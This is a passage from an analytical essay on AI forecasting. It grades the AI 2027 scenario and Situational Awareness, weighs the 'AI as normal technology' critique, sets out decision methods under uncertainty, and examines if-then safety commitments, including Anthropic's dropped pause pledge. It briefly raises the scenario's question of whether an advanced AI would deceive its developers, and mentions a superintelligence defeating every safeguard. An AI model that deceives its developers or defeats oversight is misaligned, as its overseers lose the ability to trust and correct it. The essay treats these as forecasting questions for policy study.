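The forecasters had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. By the end of the year, they thought the speed-up was roughly what they had originally assumed for the start of the story. This measure received a grade of only 17%, but a grade for pace is a poor summary when the starting point was wrong. One of the forecasters explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that the grade was so low mainly because they had revised the starting point, and that they weren't sure how best to count such a change.

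The overall figure of 65% also depends on how the measures are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged within each category first, which gave 58–66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They sensibly prefer the lower figure because they are less uncertain about the amount of computing power than about what it can achieve. Even a single measure can be ambiguous, since time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the website's curve, which contained an error.

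### From behind the story to ahead of it

By August 2026 the grade had risen to 70–90%, but Lifland and colleagues had removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The coding score was one of the worst misses, so the higher grade doesn't show that progress sped up.

Their largest numerical error in August was in predicting how many people would name AI as an important problem. They had expected a large increase, but the survey they used showed none. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before.

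The section "China Wakes Up" was a more serious miss. In mid-2026 of the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI research into one project and sends most new chips to one enormous site. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this, although the story's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind seemed roughly right. The error matters to the plot because a state-backed Chinese project two months behind is the main reason OpenBrain's committee is reluctant to slow down. Without that project, the race ending needs another cause. Competition among American companies might be one, since the real gaps between them are smaller than in the story, but the US government has much more power over American companies than over Chinese ones.

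In November the comparison reversed. Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up of 1.7 from METR's report on Anthropic, and that figure put reality five months ahead of the story. This test differed from the earlier ones. It covered one measure at one company, whereas the August grade combined several measures across the industry.

It is also the kind of measure that had received the 17% grade. Perhaps either AI's contribution to research grew extremely quickly during 2026, or nobody can yet measure it well enough to grade a story. If METR's low estimate is right, AI probably still contributes less than it does in the story, where it was already making algorithms improve 50% faster by early 2026.

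Other evidence from the same month points the other way. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that AI could do inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than it does in *AI 2027*. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so his findings and METR's are mostly about different companies. The two sets of findings also measure different things, and AI could double the speed of research by doing many short tasks even if it still fails at most long ones.

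In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and also against making plans that would fail if it arrived then.

These grades all cover the part of the story that was easier to predict. The forecasters wrote in 2025 that their predictions up to the end of 2026 were much better grounded than the rest, because for that period they could mostly extend existing trends. An accurate pace so far is some evidence about when AI might automate research, but very little evidence about whether that AI would deceive its developers or how a government committee would respond.

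### A check by forecasters who expected slower progress

The forecasting company FutureSearch had helped with the timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, and its forecasters had been the most conservative contributors. They expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to delay a superhuman coder until about 2032. They were not fully independent, but they had found the story farfetched and had no reason to favor it.

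FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) lists an "unnerving number of parallels" between the story and real events. In the story, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's hacking ability had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws. In the story, OpenBrain also keeps a dangerous model to itself. Anthropic similarly restricted Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations.

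Some other parallels are weaker. In the story, new security rules push out employees who sympathize with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with the US Defense Department's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of its demands. A judge later blocked the decision. Both cases involve suspicion of people who care about safety, but in the story the government and the leading company work more and more closely together, which is nearly the opposite of what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI, which accepted the department's terms, is a better match. A story with hundreds of details will resemble some of the news, especially if the reader can choose which company to compare. FutureSearch admits that it couldn't measure how many details were right.

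FutureSearch moved its own forecast only from 2032 to 2031, which seems reasonable. The parallels made the forecasters take the later parts of the story more seriously, but they still saw the obstacles they had expected and counted the lack of news from China against the story.

### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made similar predictions a year earlier in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 because training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about threefold a year, or about tenfold combined. He also predicted trillion-dollar data centers, an arms race between the US and China, and a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Because the essay is a series of arguments rather than a story that follows characters from month to month, readers can more easily accept one claim and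 reject another, but they may find it harder to notice when two claims conflict.

Outside evaluations of the essay are less careful than the grades for *AI 2027*. For *How did Leo do?* (2026), a forum user asked Claude to check the main claims against the evidence available in March 2026, so an AI did most of the analysis. One reader thought Aschenbrenner had done well for someone writing two years earlier, except possibly on the race with China. Another argued that China spent very little on AI compared with the United States, and that its government was holding back Chinese companies by delaying imports of Nvidia chips. The evaluators agreed that they had paid too little attention to China and added a section about it.

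Aschenbrenner's essay and *AI 2027* thus seem to share their most important error so far. Their agreement about China was never strong evidence, because the writers came from the same small community and had worked at OpenAI. Someone testing a plan against detailed stories would learn more from one by a Chinese official or an economist than from a third by a former OpenAI researcher.

### A story as a recommendation

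In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another long story, but this one, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is "a recommendation, not a prediction." In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarizes the reasoning as a belief that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Kokotajlo also presented the story as a proposal on a podcast that month (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). By contrast, the forecasters wrote the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* as the most likely route to a good outcome from a bad starting point, and did not endorse many of the choices in it.

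A recommendation is better judged by whether each step could work and what happens if one fails than by the speed of events, since governments may ignore a good plan. Multiplying the chances of ten steps at 80% each is also less damaging here, because people carrying out a plan can notice that a step has failed and try something else.

A detailed scenario can give critics numbers to work with, which a general call for "international monitoring" would not. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would trace existing AI chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centers, which the other side's auditors could inspect. The planners estimate that this would find 98.5% of the chips, so critics can argue about the remaining 1.5%. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, for example, 300,000 would still be missing, enough for a large secret project.

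The story's politics are less convincing. One reader commented that it seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The reader also asked why the US government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies, which might be popular with voters. A single recommended path can leave out alternatives like this one, whether or not they are likely.

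The timetable may already be too slow. Alexander expected that developing the technology to monitor the licensed data centers would take one or two years, so it would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028 at the earliest. By November, the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They now recommended that the whole industry pause first and governments negotiate the agreement afterward.

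## Is it a mistake to plan around transformative AI?

Some critics think governments shouldn't plan around forecasts of transformative AI. They argue that AI will change society slowly, that the probabilities of disaster are guesses, and that speculation distracts from present harms. They also argue that forecasts help cause what they predict, often to the forecaster's benefit.

### AI as normal technology

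The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their "normal" technologies include ones with effects as large as electricity's. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

They distinguish AI *methods*, the *applications* that companies build with them, and the *adoption* of those applications. A language model that can pass the bar exam is an advance in methods. But a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions, as Narayanan pointed out in a talk for the World Bank, so somebody has to build a product that helps with real cases and rarely makes things up. Then lawyers have to learn when to trust it, firms have to reorganize their work, and courts may have to change their rules. A better model does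 little to speed up these later steps.

Electricity is their main historical example. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet productivity growth in Britain and the United States slowed between 1890 and 1913, according to the economist Paul David in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light. According to History News Network, factories gained little at first because owners kept layouts designed for steam. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts, so owners stacked the floors around it and put some machines close to it even if that slowed the work. Replacing the engine with an electric motor barely improved productivity until owners redesigned factories on a single floor.

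The economist Paul Krugman agrees that electrification is a good comparison. But in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), he gives equal weight to other cases, such as the productivity boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s, which faded disappointingly early. A technology can take decades to raise productivity, and the gains can then be smaller than people hoped.

A correct forecast about which tasks AI can do can still lead to a wrong forecast about jobs, as radiology shows. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that projections now show the profession growing for decades, though not because anyone has identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI. Medicine is unusually regulated, so the example may not apply to programmers or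 translators.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people misread the figures on AI's rapid spread. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In his talk, Narayanan cited estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, as his figures imply, it raises overall productivity by about 0.1–0.9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted that AI use would reach 18% of work hours by 2030. On the same assumption, that would raise productivity by 4.5%, a large gain for one technology in a few years but far short of an industrial revolution.

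### Evidence from the economy in 2026

Money is moving into AI quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in combined annualized revenue by July 2026. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents a projection that spending on data centers, power and chips will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would be larger, relative to the economy, than the railroad, highway and telecommunications booms.

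This spending reflects what investors expect from AI, and they could be wrong. According to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*, the economist Jared Bernstein puts the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and thinks it needs $2–3 trillion, roughly seven to ten times as much, to justify the investment.

The measured effects of AI are much smaller. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve economists report that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Effects on jobs appear small and mixed. Productivity has picked up recently, but they think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI.

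In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that data centers and the accompanying stock market boom have raised GDP by about 0.6% and cut unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These effects come from spending and don't measure how well AI works. Building something useless on the same scale, with the same rise in share prices, would have a similar effect for a while.

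Workers' impressions are an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up their work. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Coding agents have improved enormously since, so the slowdown is out of date. The programmers' misjudgment is still a reason for caution about employee surveys, including those behind the estimates of faster research at Anthropic.

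Narayanan and Kapoor correctly predicted small economic effects, but so did their best-known opponents. In November 2025 they and three of the *AI 2027* forecasters published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI," meaning AI that does virtually everything as well as top humans, but faster and cheaper, and that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, it would not be normal at all.

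Weak productivity figures in 2026 therefore hardly help decide between the two views. Suppose the chance of small effects by now was 95% if the slow view is right and 85% if the fast view is right. Someone who began with even odds should now give the slow view a 53% chance.

The joint statement also contains a prediction that already looks too cautious. Both sides expected that in early 2029, then more than three years away, AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. About six months after the statement, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Mathematical results are easier to check than most scientific ones, and people chose the problem, so the prediction may still hold in a narrower form.

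### Would capable AI spread slowly?

*AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Factory owners took decades to redesign their buildings for electricity, partly because dynamos couldn't plan or carry out the redesign. Sufficiently capable AI, by contrast, could study a company, plan its reorganization, write the software and train the staff.

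Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the technology. An AI can't make patients in a clinical trial recover faster, for example, or vote for a change in the law. This is one version of the bottleneck argument, and it is more convincing for medicine and construction than for work people already do entirely on computers. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

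Slow diffusion is also more reassuring about jobs than about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to intervene. But replacing office workers across an economy requires thousands of companies to adopt AI, while a cyberattack requires only one group to use it once. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview for this reason. For dangers like this, when somebody first has the capability matters much more than when most firms have it.

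In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan put more emphasis on how advanced AI may become. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. They still expect the speed of human and organizational change to determine the pace of transformation.

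Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to explain how they differ from other camps. Enthusiasts claim that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and skeptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the skeptics about this obstacle, then ask how to reduce the delay, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations.

They also argue that AI performs better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended work, and that the gap is growing. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. This is useful evidence because most measurements of faster AI research, including METR's at Anthropic, rely heavily on tasks that are easy to check. The result is early, though, and they intend to repeat the test with newer models.

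This position is more persuasive than a flat prediction that AI will take decades to spread, but it also makes that prediction less secure. If institutions set the pace, reforming them changes it. The more bottlenecks Kapoor and colleagues help to remove, the less reason there is to expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor criticize a narrower practice, the use of probabilities of human extinction from AI to justify laws. They think a forecaster can persuade a skeptic only with similar past cases, a reliable theory, or a good record on similar questions.

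Estimates of the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact are better supported than estimates of the chance of an AI takeover. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI forecasters have no similar record of small takeovers to extrapolate from, and no theory connects computing power to the chance of losing control.

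People have tried to find past cases anyway. In *AI Reference Classes* (2023), Zachary Freitas Groff combined reference classes in different ways and got probabilities of extinction from AGI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He concludes that there is a case for concern that doesn't depend on speculation. But the highest figure is about 1,700 times the lowest, so the answer depends largely on the choice of reference class, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

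Experts' judgments vary widely too. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

A good record on other questions wouldn't settle the matter, because exaggerating small risks barely affects a forecaster's ordinary scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it could take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably which is better. If they answer the same questions, it still takes about 100,000.

 

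These weaknesses matter more when a government uses the numbers to restrict people's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state that tells companies not to release a model should give them a reason based on more than a hunch. The numbers can also mislead the officials who use them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, though that figure, taken literally, would justify emergency measures.

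Part of this objection has weakened since 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor always accepted that people could usefully forecast milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects, and researchers have now scored many such forecasts. Most groups underestimated AI's technical progress, so the record doesn't support the suspicion that forecasters habitually exaggerate AI's future abilities. But as the 2022 tournament suggested, accuracy on such questions doesn't show whose probability of extinction to trust. Predicted dates for AGI fall somewhere between these two kinds of forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had failed.

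The best reply came from a reader who commented on the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, but they have no reference class, theory or scored record for that claim either. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle in a democracy, but it only determines who must justify their position and doesn't show that the risk is low.

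### Does speculation crowd out present problems?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made this objection about nanotechnology and human enhancement in *If and Then* (2007). He noticed that many ethical arguments begin with an "if" and continue with a "then" that needs attention now, and that people forget the "if" along the way. For example, if medicine could stop aging, then we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. That is a legitimate question about an imaginary situation, but it can turn into the claim that anyone who doubts anti-aging research today is helping to kill people.

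Nordmann thought ethical concern was scarce and that people shouldn't waste it on incredible futures. He also warned against treating a possible future as one that will happen, a mistake that is easy to find in discussions of AI. Some readers, for example, took *AI 2027* for a prophecy.

Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that people can't tell which future problems deserve attention until they have thought about them, so a ban on speculation would leave new science without ethical guidance. Unlikely scenarios can also help people discover what they value. She defends spending *some* time on speculation well, but she doesn't say how much, and Nordmann's complaint was about the amount.

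The history of AI since then supports Roache's view. Convincing fake videos and machines that write students' essays were speculative topics in 2008, and both are now ordinary problems. Societies that had thought about them earlier would have been better prepared.

Critics have applied Nordmann's worry to AI. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a focus on existential risk distracts from harms people can already observe. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the factual part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no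 less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry. It's much weaker evidence about legislators, journalists and foundations, whose time and money are limited. A hearing on superintelligence takes an afternoon that a committee could have spent on deepfakes. Researchers could measure this by checking whether hearings and bills on present harms became less common after the sudden rise in congressional concern in September 2026.

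The two may also compete less than the objection assumes. Independent audits and whistleblower protection would help with both biased software and dangerous models. A reviewer at Jotwell points out that the argument against drastic restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes or job losses.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies began to use it as a schedule because they expected their competitors to keep to it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy."

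A forecast of a race can work the same way. Suppose a company would test a new model for six months if it believed its nearest rival was a year behind. A respected forecaster says the rival is two months behind, so the company tests for one month. The rival sees the early release and shortens its own tests. The forecast has caused a race, even if the rival was a year behind at the start.

Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s, American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. In September 1961, it estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said in 1967 that with better information the United States would not have needed to build such a large arsenal.

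Governments have planned around expected advances in AI before. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers for AI. Britain and the United States started large programs of their own in 1983, partly because they feared Japan would dominate the industry. The Japanese project ended without achieving its main goals.

Warnings about a technology can speed up its development. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, because his writing interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding, and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know what led to OpenAI's founding.

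There are also examples of caution. When the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute in a speech in October 2023, he quoted a statement by AI experts about the risk of extinction. The statement gave no date or probability.

Readers can also take both lessons from the same forecast. *On different worldviews* mentions reports that US Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. In a May 2025 interview, the *New York Times* asked Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause. *AI 2027* was mistaken about a state-backed Chinese project, and that sort of error could encourage a race.

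These cases show that forecasts of powerful AI have caused both racing and caution, but nobody has measured which effect is larger overall. If worried forecasters stayed silent, the public debate would still include forecasts from companies and investors.

### Who gains from a forecast?

Many people who forecast AI have something to gain from being believed. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes factions in the AI debate whose positions reflect business revenue or national security interests as well as their views of the technology. Companies can more easily raise money for data centers if investors expect AGI soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund focused on AI after publishing *Situational Awareness*, so he profits if other investors share his view.

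Interests can also affect the measurements that forecasts rely on. OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of one of its models in a public ranking, and that version differed substantially from the one it released.

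Narayanan and Kapoor point to motives other than money. They argue that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that in the AI safety community a high estimate of the risk has become a way to show commitment. Skeptics have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor are themselves writing a book about AI as normal technology and have founded a research organization around their worldview.

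A forecaster's stake in the outcome is a reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. AI company leaders have had the strongest financial motive to exaggerate, yet they did best in Benjamin Todd's comparison of past forecasts. The practical response is to give less weight to claims that only an interested party can check, and more to predictions with specific dates, which anyone can score.

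### Preparing without a date

Officials can test these objections by removing the date from a plan and seeing which objections still apply. For example, a government that wants to train inspectors to examine AI companies only needs to believe that dangerous AI could plausibly arrive during the inspectors' careers. The objection that the numbers are unreliable is then much weaker, because the plan is equally sensible whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 10%.

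The argument that AI will spread slowly doesn't count against this plan either. In their joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor support independent audits and more technical expertise in government. Their argument is much stronger against measures that make sense only if change is fast, such as restricting advanced AI to a few companies. If the transition takes 40 years, society would live with the harms of that concentration of power for decades.

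Nordmann's objection and the risk of feeding a race apply to all anticipation, whether or not it gives dates. Scenarios also take up officials' time, and a story about a Chinese project can alarm a government even if it gives no date. These are reasons to limit the time spent on speculation and to describe rivals carefully. They apply to the critics' own expectations too, since a company that hears AI will take decades to change society may decide that its safety precautions can wait.

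## How can anyone act on forecasts this uncertain?

People who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive can still agree on what to do now, if preparing is cheap enough. Suppose a government can prepare for an early arrival at a cost of 1 unit. An early arrival would cause 20 units of damage without preparation and 5 with it. A late arrival would cause no damage, because the government would have time to prepare later.

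If *p* is the chance of an early arrival, the expected cost is 20*p* without preparation and 1 + 5*p* with it, so preparing has the lower expected cost whenever *p* is above 1/15, or about 7%. An official who puts the chance at 15% expects a cost of 1.75 with preparation and 3 without, while one who puts it at 60% expects 4 and 12. Their estimates differ by a factor of four, but both should prepare. The objection that such probabilities are unreliable is weaker here, because the officials only need to know whether the chance is above about 7%.

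The threshold moves a lot when the costs change:

| Change to the example | Prepare if the chance is above |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Preparing costs 6 instead of 1 | 40% |
| Preparing cuts the damage only from 20 to 18 | 50% |
| Preparing also does harm of 3 if AI arrives late | 22% |

After any one of these changes, the official who says 15% should not prepare and the one who says 60% should, so their disagreement about the forecast matters again. Sarma and colleagues list harms that belong in the last row, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or restrictions that stop defenders from using AI. They warn that these harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

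They also point out that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution. If preparing prevents damage of 15,000 instead of 15, it is worthwhile at any chance above 0.007%, so the decision depends on a damage estimate that nobody can check. They advise starting with measures that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as building technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI models. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if transformative AI arrives early, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense mainly if it arrives late.

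### Testing a plan against many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a more systematic method at RAND and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). *Robust decision making* is for problems where people can't agree on the probabilities. Scenario planners usually work with a handful of futures, but this method uses a computer to simulate hundreds or thousands:

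1. Propose a plan and decide what would count as failure.
2. Simulate the plan in many futures, varying all the uncertain quantities together.
3. Find the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Revise the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again.

People still have to judge whether the conditions in step 3 are likely enough to worry about, but that is a much narrower question than how likely each possible future is.

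Water planners have used the method because climate models disagree about future rainfall. Lempert and David Groves applied it to the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. The plan did badly mainly when a drier climate coincided with a sharp drop in imported water and less rain soaking into the ground. A better plan expanded water recycling and groundwater storage early, then added other investments only if monitoring showed that shortages were coming.

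A regulator could test an AI policy the same way, without knowing when AGI will arrive. Suppose it plans to review every new frontier model and has five teams, each of which needs 90 days per review. It can do about 20 reviews a year, which is enough if four companies each produce a new model every three months, for a total of 16. But if six companies produce models at that rate, or four companies produce one every two months, there will be 24 models to review. The plan fails if the number of new models grows too much, so the regulator could train reserve staff or review only models that are much more capable than the last one.

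A real analysis would be much harder. Water planners have long records of rainfall and river flow, and they understand the physics fairly well. AI forecasters disagree about the basic structure of their models, and running a bad model many times doesn't improve it. Analysts also have to choose which futures to include. Every plan fails in a future where a superintelligence defeats every safeguard, and leaving that future out requires a judgment about its probability. Sarma and colleagues recommend aiming for plans that do reasonably well in many futures, but they sort policies by judgment instead of simulation.

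### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

The water agency's better plan postponed some spending until there was evidence of a shortage. Sarma and colleagues want AI policy to work similarly. They want officials to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and to decide in advance which observations, or *triggers*, would make them reconsider.

Whether waiting for a trigger is wise depends on how reliably it gives enough warning. In the example at the start, a government that waits for a warning sign before preparing loses 1 + 5 in an early arrival if the warning comes in time, and 20 if it doesn't. Ignoring false alarms, the official who gives an early arrival a 15% chance should wait only if the warning would come in time at least 60% of the time. For the official who gives it a 60% chance, the warning would have to come in time at least 95% of the time.

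Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to what a model can do while it is still inside the company, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before its release. Help for displaced workers can respond to job losses as they occur, but governments have to build the means of delivering it beforehand, since expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years.

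The first of their two example triggers is AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. This had probably not happened by December 2026, but it is hard to be sure. The best 50% time horizon in METR's spring results was about 16 hours. Three weeks of full-time work is 120 hours, which is 2.9 doublings longer. If horizons double every 4.3 months, AI would reach 120 hours around spring 2027. But if "can complete" means success 80% of the time, the starting point is 3.1 hours, and AI would reach 120 hours in early 2028.

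The Riemann proof shows how vague this trigger is. Claude and Levent Alpöge worked on it for six weeks and produced 17 million lines of code. That could count as a software project, but the code was a mathematical proof, and Alpöge guided the approach.

The second trigger is the substantial automation of more than half of AI research, and outsiders can't tell whether this has happened. Mother Jones reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic responded to METR's November report by saying that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much." The percentage also depends on whether one counts tasks or time. Suppose AI does 60 of the 100 tasks in a project, but those 60 used to take only 20% of the researchers' time. The automated share is 60% by number of tasks but 20% by time, and only the first figure passes the threshold. Sarma and colleagues want the leading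 companies to measure this in a standard way, though they expect each company to be reluctant to go first.

Some of the other indicators suggested in the RAND report have clearly changed. Its table, from early 2026, puts AI well below expert level on two tests of unfamiliar reasoning, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2. The best FrontierMath score reached 94% by September. The ARC-AGI-2 rating was hard to defend even at publication, because the report elsewhere gives a score of about 85% for one of Google's models.

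Sarma and colleagues would use these indicators to structure regular reviews, and they warn against letting any one of them set off an automatic response. AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, such as professional exams, and no single one changed policy much. Regular reviews are more realistic than an automatic rule, but they make it easy to look at the evidence each year and never act. A government could reduce that risk by deciding in advance who has to respond to a trigger, and by when, without fixing the response.

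### If-then commitments

A company can set its response in advance by making an *if-then commitment*. It promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who defined transformative AI in 2016, explains the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

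In his main example, the capability is advising a novice well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The novice has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A company with such a model may release it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get this advice from it. The company must also protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them.

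The commitments don't require people to agree on when the capability will arrive. People who think it is imminent can expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive can expect the company to do little more than run tests. Karnofsky also hoped that companies would use the commitments to plan ahead, for example by hiring security staff before a dangerous model existed.

It is hard to know when a model has reached the threshold. The most informative experiment would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build a weapon, but nobody can do this safely. Researchers can use a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that doesn't spread between people, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests are much simpler and consist of questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on these is probably a poor weapons adviser, but one that does well might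 be too, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work.

Karnofsky's answer was to leave a margin by applying the safeguards when a model seems close to the threshold. He thought voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing toward large profits, and that the method would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. He also acknowledged that it suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

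### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI. The policy worked at least once, in May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

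In February 2026, however, the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain itself, it had a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

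Competition was the other main reason. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest security standards alone. RAND had called its top standard, designed to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, "currently not possible."

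The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Karnofsky had recommended escape clauses like this in 2024 so that responsible companies wouldn't fall behind. But the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions under competitive pressure, when a company is most tempted to cut corners and the restrictions are most needed.

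The commitment also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Ambiguous test results make this problem worse, because the people who interpret them work for the company that would have to add the safeguards or pause.

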